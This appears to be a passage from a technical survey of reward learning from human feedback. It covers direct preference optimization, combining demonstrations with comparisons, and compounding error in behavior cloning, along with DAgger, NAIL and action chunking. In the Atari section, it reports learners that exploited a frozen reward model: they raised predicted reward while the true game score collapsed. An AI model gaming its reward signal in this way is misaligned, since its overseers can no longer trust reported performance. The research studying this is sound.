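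The researchers also tested comparisons against scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari. But a computer calculated the scores in this test as exact totals, so the result shows that totals of widely varying size are hard to fit. It doesn't measure the harm from people's inconsistency.

It also isn't entirely clear what people are judging when they compare clips. In the driving game Enduro, a learner earns points by passing other cars, but it rarely passes any by trying random actions. People preferred clips in which the car was making progress toward passing, even if it hadn't passed anyone yet. The reward model therefore included some of the value of what might happen next, much as TAMER's scores do. This helped the learner do better than the same kind of program trained on the game's real points.

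### Direct preference optimization

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the text generated so far, and the learner's attempt is an answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that these comparisons are typically cheaper to collect than the written answers used as demonstrations.

The standard method fits a reward model r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, then trains the policy π to maximize

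E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model before this stage and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and helps preserve their variety. But this method requires a separate reward model, and the policy has to keep generating answers during training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the comparisons themselves. They start from the known solution to the problem above:

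π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. No one can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Since both answers have the same prompt, the terms with Z(x) cancel, and the difference depends only on how much more or less probable each answer has become. If y₁ is the answer the person preferred and y₂ is the other, the loss is

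−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 3 and 2, and β = 1. The best policy makes the first answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the second. Conversely, if a policy makes the first answer 2.7 times as probable, the implied difference in reward is log 2.7, or about 1, and the implied chance that a person prefers the first answer is 73%. The policy therefore gives the same information about preferences as a separate reward model would.

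Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, with a larger change for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way around. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. On models with up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that their method controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and was at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue. The method still assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes fairly well how people choose. It also learns from stored pairs, so no one judges new answers from the policy as it changes.

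### Saying what is better about it

In a comparison, people usually judge which of two attempts is better overall, and they may not have a clear answer. Suppose one robot moves toast to a plate with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to compare attempts on several named criteria, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating.

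A person watches videos of two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each criterion, or marks them as equal. A single reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion and predicts a score, using the Bradley-Terry model for each criterion separately. The policy then trains on both good and bad attempts by a form of behavior cloning. Its instructions include each attempt's scores, so it learns what fast, slow, clean and unhygienic attempts look like. To get good behavior, the user asks for high scores. The cycle can then repeat, with people comparing the robot's new attempts.

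The researchers tested this on a robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. They compared it with a version that used a single overall preference and with cloning on the original demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts. The single-preference version received about as many labels as the main method on most tasks, so its annotators had to watch far more pairs of videos.

| Task | Named criteria | One overall preference | Cloning with successful attempts |
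|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The bowl task favors the new method because the right bowl changes between attempts, which a single overall preference can't express. Excluding that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, so the advantage remains large. It was much smaller on a simulated task of putting two objects in boxes, where the success rate was 84% with named criteria and 79% with a single preference, a difference within the margin of error.

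Naming criteria also made each label about 1.85 times as fast to collect, because one viewing of the videos produced several labels. A pair with five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall question. The researchers chose the criteria in advance for three of the four real tasks, so the results are better evidence that separating criteria helps than that letting people invent their own does. When people did write their own criteria for the toast task, they used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

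People's attention also shifted as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, most labels were about whether the robot had made each fold properly. Later, more of them were about wrinkles and the final alignment. Because each label names its criterion, the reward model can learn that the alignment is poor without lowering its score for the folds. With TAMER's two keys, the same shift would appear only as less praise for the same behavior.

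## Starting from demonstrations and continuing with feedback

The robot that folded shorts had learned from demonstrations before anyone compared its attempts. If it had started with random movements, most comparisons would have been between two attempts that both missed the cloth. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that random exploration produces little variety, so people can't tell the learner much by comparing its attempts.

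Comparisons also convey information slowly. A choice between two attempts provides at most one bit, so it takes about ten answers to single out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, even if the person never makes a mistake. A demonstration shows a whole solution, although it may be clumsy and can't cover every situation. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) therefore uses demonstrations to find roughly the right behavior and comparisons to refine it.

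### Four places to use the demonstrations

Seeding means using demonstrations to initialize or constrain a learner that people then teach by feedback. A programmer can do this in four places:

| Where the demonstrations enter | What the programmer does | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Clones the demonstrations before using feedback | Until later training overwrites it |
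| Initial reward model | Uses IRL to set the first reward weights | Until feedback overwrites them |
| Stored experience | Adds the demonstrated steps to the learner's training examples | As long as they stay in storage |
| Penalty | Lowers the reward when the policy departs from the cloned one | Throughout training |

Many methods use more than one of these approaches. Language-model training commonly uses the first and the last, by cloning written answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then penalizing departures from the resulting model during RLHF.

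In *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback*, Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021) give every demonstrated action a score of +1 and store it with the scores that people give the learner. The model that predicts people's scores then has examples of good actions from the start. But any mistakes in the demonstrations also get +1, and later scores have to outweigh them.

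The penalty needs some care with actions that the demonstrator never took. Suppose the demonstrator could go left or right in a certain state and went left all eight times. Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, add one imaginary example of each action to the counts, so the cloned policy goes left with probability 9/10 and right with probability 1/10. Suppose feedback then shows that going right is worth one point more. With a penalty of λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy is again the cloned one reweighted by exp(reward/λ). The learner goes right 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.25. Without the imaginary examples, the cloned probability of going right would be zero, and no reward could raise it.

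### A helpful seed and a misleading one

Suppose a self-driving car is learning how its owner wants it to merge onto a highway. Reward function A gives the most weight to saving time, and B to leaving wide gaps. The two start out equally likely. The owner then demonstrates a merge into a tight gap, which is four times as likely under A as under B. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now 4:1 in favor of A, so A has a probability of 80%.

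The car then asks the owner to compare pairs of merges. Suppose the owner would give each answer with probability 70% if A were true and 30% if B were true, so each answer favors A by 7:3. One answer changes the odds to 28:3 (just over 90%). Without the demonstration, the odds would be 7:3 (70%) after one answer, 49:9 (84%) after two and 343:27 (93%) after three. The demonstration therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed for 90% confidence from three to one.

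But people don't always want a car to drive as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred a less aggressive style than their own. If the owner really wants B and each answer favors B by 7:3, the car still starts with odds of 4:1 against B from the demonstration. The probability of B reaches only 88% after four answers, so the car needs a fifth. Without the demonstration, it would have needed three.

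The programmer can limit the damage by trusting the demonstration less. Palan and colleagues give reward weights w a starting probability proportional to exp(β w·Φ), where Φ contains the demonstration's feature totals and β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. Halving β takes the square root of the odds, so 4:1 becomes 2:1:

| Odds from the demonstration | Comparisons needed if A is true | Comparisons needed if B is true |
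|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (no demonstration) | 3 | 3 |
| 2:1 for A | 2 | 4 |
| 4:1 for A | 1 | 5 |

These counts assume that every answer is correct. An owner who answers with these probabilities would give a wrong answer 30% of the time, and each wrong answer would cancel a correct one, so the car would usually need more comparisons.

### Choosing questions after the demonstration

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, applies the same reasoning to a continuous range of reward weights. After the demonstration, a program generates two new trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. The person ranks them with the original demonstration. If one of the new trajectories comes first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one reasonable option.

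In simulation, DemPref learned reward functions with fewer questions than a standard method that used only comparisons. Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a seven-joint robot arm on a reaching task, which took each person about 30 minutes. Participants rated DemPref as better than IRL at learning what they wanted, and they preferred using it. This suggests that adding comparisons to demonstrations helps. The user study doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped, because participants didn't try using comparisons alone.

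In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards. The robot can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstrations, and if it asks first, it may waste questions on something the person was about to show it. The proof assumes that the robot's questions don't affect the demonstrations, so the result might not hold if people changed their demonstrations in response. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the method to questions in which the person picks the best of several options.

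Bıyık and colleagues also found that the earlier way of choosing questions could make them too hard to answer. Suppose the car knows only that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the range in half, but the owner couldn't tell them apart. Their program instead maximizes

H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. For 24.9 against 25.1, both terms are close to one bit, so the question is nearly worthless. Asking about 22 and 28 would be more useful, because the owner probably has a clear preference that the car can't yet predict. The robot stops asking when the expected benefit of another question is less than its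 cost in the person's time.

### One demonstration for TAMER

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, used IRL to initialize the reward model in TAMER, which learns to predict a person's scores. Their version of TAMER also plans ahead by simulating routes. It updates its estimates only for states on those routes, so the learner may keep returning to places where it has already received praise. The trainer can't correct this by scoring places the learner never reaches.

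The test was a 30-cell maze. The goal was next to the start but on the other side of a wall, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The trainer steered through the maze once with a keyboard, and Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method turned this demonstration into a reward function. The trainer then scored the learner's moves until the learner found the shortest route. Li, Gomez and colleagues repeated this ten times for each of four discount factors, with and without the demonstration.

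With the demonstration, the learner needed fewer scores and fewer moves at every discount factor. When the discount factor was 0.9 or 0.99, it learned the shortest route in three or four attempts, compared with five to eight without the demonstration. At 0.9, the share of negative scores fell from 76% to 61%, so the trainer spent less time correcting mistakes.

The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which learner had received the demonstration. The maze was also so small that a good demonstration contained a complete solution. The experiment shows that a demonstration can bring a learner to places where a person can score it, but it doesn't show how much time ordinary users would save on a harder task.

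### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested combining demonstrations with comparisons on harder tasks, nine Atari games in which the learner couldn't see the score. The learner first cloned the demonstrations, then went through the same cycle of practice and comparisons as in Christiano and colleagues' system. The program also added the demonstrations to the learner's stored experience and kept them there, though it eventually discarded old steps from the learner's own play.

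In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that based its answers on the game's score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The demonstrations mattered most in games where random play rarely makes progress. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, it did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Often, using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using them all.

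Seeding the learner with demonstrations also hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation alone, unless the program also generated comparisons that always ranked a demonstrated clip above one from the learner's early play. These automatic comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in Breakout, because the demonstrators had missed the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

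When contractors made the comparisons instead of the program, the learner performed about as well in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tended to prefer clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. A similar preference had helped Christiano and colleagues' learner in Enduro, but here it guided exploration less reliably than the demonstrations did, and sometimes trapped the learner in repetitive behavior that the reward model scored highly.

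Ibarz and colleagues then checked whether comparisons were still necessary once the reward model was good. They took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new learner from scratch. This was not significantly better in any game than training the policy and the reward model together, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new learner found behavior that the model wrongly scored highly, so its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

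If feedback continues, such behavior soon appears in the clips, and an annotator can mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in performance during joint training, especially when some labels were wrong, but the learner persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze it. A learner that starts well from demonstrations therefore still needs to be checked throughout training.

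### How much practice the demonstrations save

Tiapkin and colleagues proved how much a penalty for departing from the cloned policy can reduce the learner's practice. Their first result depends on three quantities:

- The demonstrator's expected return is at most ε_E below the highest possible return, V\*.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the cloned one, added up over an attempt, is at most d.
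- Reinforcement learning finds a policy whose return, after subtracting the penalty, is at most ε_RL below the best possible.

The final policy's return is then at most ε_E + ε_RL + λd below V\*. The demonstrator's policy has a return of at least V\* − ε_E and a penalty of at most λd, so its return after the penalty is at least V\* − ε_E − λd. The policy that reinforcement learning finds is at most ε_RL worse than the demonstrator's after the penalty. Since the penalty is never negative, the learned policy's return before the penalty is at least as high as its return after it.

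With N demonstrations, d is roughly proportional to 1/N. The programmer can therefore make λ larger in proportion to N without weakening the guarantee. A larger λ keeps the learner closer to the cloned policy, so it has fewer alternatives to explore. For a task with S states, A actions and a horizon of H, the number of practice attempts needed to get within ε of the best return is at most about

H⁶S³A² / (Nε²),

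ignoring constants and logarithms. Twice as many demonstrations halve this bound. The actual number is not a useful forecast, since H⁶S³A² is already 4 billion for a task with ten steps, ten states and two actions.

The same rate holds when the learner has to infer the reward from comparisons. In this version, people compare pairs of trajectories from the cloned policy, and the learner then practices with the resulting reward model. The proof assumes that:

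- the task has a finite number of states, or rewards and transitions that are linear in known features;
- the demonstrations are independent and come from a nearly optimal demonstrator;
- the probability of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference in return, as in the Bradley-Terry model;
- there are enough demonstrations and comparisons to begin with.

The theorem guarantees that more demonstrations reduce the number of practice attempts needed. They don't reduce the minimum number of comparisons, which depends on the size of the task, the desired accuracy and how strongly people's choices respond to differences in return. The theorem also doesn't cover a poor demonstrator, such as the one in Enduro.

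*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related guarantee for learners that keep receiving comparisons as they practice. It bounds regret, the total return a learner loses by not behaving optimally from the start. Every term in the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, as long as the demonstrations include each of the expert's state-action pairs often enough.

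### LEOPARD: one ranking for both signals

If demonstrations only set the starting point, later training can erase what the learner got from them. Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, avoids this by refitting the reward model to both demonstrations and human comparisons in every round. It treats both as rankings. People compare clips by ranking one above another, and LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above everything the learner has done so far. People can also rank the demonstrations against each other or supply examples of failure, which LEOPARD ranks below the learner's attempts.

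For each trajectory τ with something ranked below it, the reward model assigns the probability

exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ ranked below τ and β again measures reliability. With only one trajectory below τ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The program adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities as high as possible, while also discouraging abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next.

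Suppose β = 1 and the reward model correctly ranks two demonstrations, with returns of 3 and 2, and assigns a return of 0 to each of two attempts by the learner. The better demonstration gets a probability of 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 1 + 1), or 68%, and the other gets 7.4/(7.4 + 1 + 1), or 79%. The loss is −log 0.68 − log 0.79, or about 0.62. If the model overrates one of the attempts by assigning it a return of 2, the loss rises to 1.34, so the demonstrations continue to correct the reward model as the learner tries new things.

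Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per method. All the feedback was simulated. The demonstrations came from programs trained on the true reward, and a program generated noisy comparisons from the same reward. One baseline fitted a reward model by IRL and then fine-tuned it on comparisons. Another, AILP, combined comparisons with adversarial imitation. The table gives average final returns, using the best setting of each baseline for each task:

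| Task | LEOPARD, both signals | IRL, then comparisons | AILP | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 | 5,020 | 4,960 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 | 580 | −252 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 | −34 | −163 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 | 3,000 | 1,510 |

LEOPARD outperformed both baselines, but combining demonstrations with comparisons improved little on using demonstrations alone. The combined version had half the demonstrations and half the comparisons used by the single-signal versions. It scored higher than the demonstration-only version on two tasks and lower on the other two, and most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

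The two-stage baseline also did worse than IRL with demonstrations alone. On Ant, it ended at −766, while IRL reached 1,780 with twice as many demonstrations. Fine-tuning may have erased what the reward model had learned from the demonstrations. However, this baseline used demonstrations to initialize only the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that LEOPARD would beat a method that clones a policy first, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

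### AIHF: a reward whose best policy fits the demonstrations

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine the signals differently. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for a reward function R that maximizes

w₁ · E[log π_R(demonstrations)] + E[log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))].

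Here, π_R is the policy that maximizes R minus a penalty for departing from an initial model, and w₁ is the weight on the demonstrations. The first term is high when π_R is likely to produce the demonstrations, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The second is the usual Bradley-Terry term for comparisons.

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy under the current reward. The second raises the reward of demonstrated and preferred behavior, and lowers the reward of rejected behavior and the policy's latest output. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the increases for demonstrated behavior and the decreases for the policy's output cancel out on average.

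Li, Zeng and colleagues use a small example to show why this might work better than two separate stages. The example has two equally good answers. The first appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations but, by chance, wins six of ten comparisons. In the two-stage method, the cloned policy starts at 50:50 and the reward model multiplies these odds by 6:4, so the final policy chooses the first answer 60% of the time. This gives the ten comparisons as much influence as the 100 demonstrations. AIHF pools the evidence instead, so it chooses the first answer with probability 56/110, or 51%.

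The two-stage method can also count the same preference twice. If people choose an answer 70% of the time in both demonstrations and comparisons, pooling the data gives 70%, whereas multiplying the two odds of 7:3 gives 49:9, or 84%. AIHF is therefore better at reproducing how often people choose each answer. But if people choose the worse answer only by mistake, 84% is the better result. An engineer can also reduce the influence of a few noisy comparisons by increasing the penalty in the second stage.

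Li, Zeng and colleagues tested AIHF on language models with one billion parameters, using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate reward model scored the answers. AIHF averaged 1.17 with 5,000 comparisons and 1.19 with 10,000, while standard RLHF averaged 0.71 and 0.90. AIHF's advantage was larger when comparisons were scarce, as the example would suggest. The demonstrations were answers that had won comparisons in the same dataset, so the two signals were more alike than if people had written the demonstrations separately.

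On a model with seven billion parameters, AIHF averaged 64.8% across six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for direct preference optimization and 59.5% for the model before this training. The researchers' hardware couldn't run the usual reinforcement learning step at this size, so they replaced it with a form of direct preference optimization. A simpler variant, which adds the cloning loss to the direct preference optimization loss, reached 64.3%. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

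AIHF also beat two-stage RLHF on three simulated robot tasks, where RLHF failed to improve on a cloned policy that was already good. The demonstrations and comparisons again came from programs trained on the true reward. The demonstrations were high-quality, but the comparisons involved only low- and medium-quality behavior. RLHF therefore had to improve a good policy using a reward model trained without any comparisons between good attempts. Ibarz and colleagues' method would have collected new comparisons from the cloned policy.

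## Whether a learner must be taught in the situations it reaches itself

Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and each step done properly earns one point. If mistakes are permanent, as when a kart falls off its track, the policy loses every point from its first mistake onward. The chance that it has made a mistake by step h is 1 − 0.99^h, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average loss of about 37 points. If the policy corrects each mistake immediately, it loses one point on average.

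The gap between a learner that never recovers from a mistake and one that recovers immediately widens as tasks get longer. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step, a learner that never recovers loses an average of 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. With immediate recovery, the loss only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Researchers call this growth compounding error. It is the main argument for teaching a learner in the states it reaches itself, since good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes.

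### The quadratic bound and DAgger's answer

Ross and Bagnell turned this arithmetic into a general bound in 2010. Let ε be the learner's error rate per step, measured on states from the expert's trajectories, and suppose each step earns at most one point. As Foster and colleagues restate the bound, the learner's expected return is at most roughly H²ε below the expert's, where H is the horizon. One factor of H is the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other is the most points one mistake can lose. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the shortfall can grow this fast even in a task with three states.

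For DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, the corresponding bound is μHε, where μ is the most that the return can fall if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. If the expert can always repair the damage within a step, μ is about 1 and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon. If the expert can't repair it, as when the kart has fallen off the track, μ can be as large as H, and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

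In the standard analysis, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Under the quadratic bound, a task twice as long could therefore need four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same.

### Counting failed attempts instead of wrong steps

Foster and colleagues argue that cloning needs less data than the quadratic bound implies. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one mistake in every attempt, in which case every attempt may go wrong, or 100 mistakes in one attempt out of 100, in which case only that attempt does. The bound has to allow for the first case. But if a candidate policy disagrees with the expert once in every demonstration, each demonstration contains evidence against it, so training should rule it out quickly.

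Their proof makes this precise by treating each demonstration as a single observation:

1. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses. The responses don't depend on the policy's parameters, so minimizing the log loss used in behavior cloning selects the policy that makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories.
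2. Standard results then limit how much the learner's distribution of trajectories can differ from the expert's. If there are N candidate policies and the expert's is among them, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is, with high probability, at most proportional to log(N)/n. The horizon doesn't appear.
3. Suppose the expert is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same state at a given step. The distance then limits ρ, the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an attempt. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because their trajectories follow the same course until the first disagreement.
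4. An attempt with no disagreement earns what the expert would have earned. An attempt with one loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the average shortfall is at most Rρ.

Together, these steps bound the shortfall by 8R log(2N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose success earns 1 point, there are a million candidate policies, and the learner has 1,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, its success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

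The opening arithmetic is still correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays at 1% as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues show that the same number of demonstrations can push the rate down, provided that several conditions hold:

- The total reward must not grow with the horizon. If every step earns a point, then R = H and the bound grows linearly, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable.
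- The candidate policies must include the expert's.
- The learner must share its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. If it has a separate policy for each step, log N grows with the horizon, and DAgger can have an advantage.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert that sometimes chooses at random, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no live method can improve on the linear bound for every set of candidate policies, even when mistakes are easy to undo. Live teaching can still do better than cloning in particular cases, such as a two-step task they constructed in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but the second can repair any mistake. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair.

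They tested the theory with attempts of 50 to 500 steps, rescaling the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same. The experts were neural networks acting deterministically, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations was largely independent of the attempts' length. In the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank as attempts got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

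In two other tasks, the shortfall grew, clearly when the learner had to close a sequence of nested brackets and slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policies that longer versions of these tasks need, and the experts' network weights were consistent with that explanation. The experiments support the theory where its conditions hold, but the experts were deterministic neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, which human demonstrators are not.

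### When the expert makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert always follows a good policy. At each step, the expert follows that policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner sees only this noisy behavior but has to do as well as the good policy.

With η = 0.05, the chance that a 200-step demonstration contains no noisy step is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. After a noisy step, the rest of the demonstration may be in states that the clean expert would never reach, where its actions reveal nothing useful about the task. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of stored demonstrations needed grows like (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows exactly how often and how the expert errs.

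With live queries, the learner acts and the noisy expert labels each state the learner reaches. If the expert slips, it produces one bad label but doesn't affect the next state, which depends on the learner's own action. With the NAIL algorithm, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to H², where H is the horizon. Increasing the horizon from 200 to 400 steps multiplies this bound by four, but multiplies the factor for stored demonstrations by another 28,500. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action, a variant of NAIL needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the horizon.

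The exponential growth is a worst case. In some of their later experiments, a little noise improved cloning, which fits earlier evidence that showing a learner unusual states can make it more robust.

The theory also applies to on-policy distillation, a method for training one language model, the student, with another as its teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives feedback on each token (a word or part of a word) given what the student has written so far. Depending on the version, the teacher either supplies the token it would have written there or scores the student's token by the probability it assigns to that token. Standard on-policy distillation draws the student's tokens at random from its predicted probabilities. The practical version of NAIL has the student write its most probable token each time, which keeps errors caused by random sampling out of the text that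 the teacher responds to.

Sriraman and colleagues first tested these methods on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the student writing out the running total. When the teacher made no errors, ordinary cloning learned fastest. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of replacing each digit with a random one, and made all its feedback random after the first wrong running total, so only about 0.3% of stored demonstrations would be free of errors. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from three million examples, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

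Standard on-policy distillation teaches the student on its own text, but it still failed because the student's random errors also triggered meaningless feedback. This feedback rule is artificial and makes an early error as damaging as possible, so the experiment illustrates the theory better than it predicts how an ordinary teacher would perform.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher had one billion parameters and the student 270 million. The student solved 9% of the problems before training. With normal sampling, the teacher solved 60%, and all the live methods did much better than cloning. The researchers then made the teacher's choice of tokens so random that it solved none. Students trained with cloning or standard on-policy distillation also solved none. NAIL still improved the student when the teacher scored the student's tokens, but the paper's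 main text and appendix disagree on whether the version with teacher-written tokens also worked.

### Experts that the learner cannot copy

The live methods' advantage with normal sampling probably has another cause. A student with about a quarter of its teacher's parameters may be unable to reproduce the teacher's behavior, however many examples it trains on. Researchers call this misspecification, and it violates the condition that the candidate policies include the expert's.

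Missing information, such as the siren that a camera can't record, can have the same effect. If the learner's best possible policy still gets 1% of the steps wrong, more demonstrations won't reduce that rate, and the mistakes can again accumulate over a longer task. Foster and colleagues confirm that the bound for a simple form of cloning includes a factor of H that more data can't remove when they measure misspecification by the error rate per step.

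Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found this pattern in simulated walking tasks. Their expert had access to the full state of the simulation, while the learner had only the last three camera images. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the rewards so the results were comparable. The cloned policy's shortfall increased strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's increased less. Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat results of Foster and colleagues and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than too little data. The two studies used similar tasks but different experts and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

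DAgger performed best on all three tasks when the simulated motors were exact. Cloning was competitive for the simple walker but fell behind for the dog and the humanoid. When the motors were noisy, an expert trained with more noise than the learner would face could be a better teacher than one trained with the same noise. Such an expert probably behaves more similarly in similar states, so the learner does less harm when it misjudges which state it is in.

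### Why robots predict blocks of actions

Most cloned robot policies now use action chunking. The robot predicts perhaps 20 actions from one camera image and carries out several of them before using a new image. This makes it slower to react, but often raises the success rate considerably. A common explanation is that a robot acting in blocks of ten makes only ten decisions in a 100-step task, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

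Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. These policies make just as many decisions as an ordinary one. In another variant, the robot picks a different delay at random for each step. The table shows success rates on a collection of 90 simulated tasks and three harder ones, using the best block length or delay:

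| Task | Latest image, one action | Blocks of actions | Older image, one action | Random delay, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Square | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Transport | 3% | 13% | 8% | 12% |
| Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

Making fewer decisions therefore can't be the main benefit. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older image helps partly because it comes from a time when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations. In a worst-case model with smooth, predictable dynamics, errors over H steps can grow like 2^H for an ordinary policy, but only like (k + 1)^(H/k) for one with a delay of k steps. For 20 steps and a delay of ten, this is 121 instead of about a million. Blocks of ten give the same figure. The guarantee assumes that the policy can still predict the expert's actions accurately that far ahead.

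An older image can also help a robot imitate behavior that depends on the past. People opening a drawer often pause at the handle before pulling. A robot that sees only the latest image can't tell how long it has waited, so at each step it may pull too early or keep waiting.

On the harder tasks, a fixed delay wasn't enough. A policy trained on blocks learns to predict the same action from images of many different ages, and Lazzati and colleagues compare it to an ensemble, a group of models that predicts better than its individual members. Choosing the delay at random uses this variety, and it also matched blocks of actions on three tasks with a real robot arm. But averaging the predictions gave only 42% on Tool Hang, so it isn't clear exactly why the variety helps.

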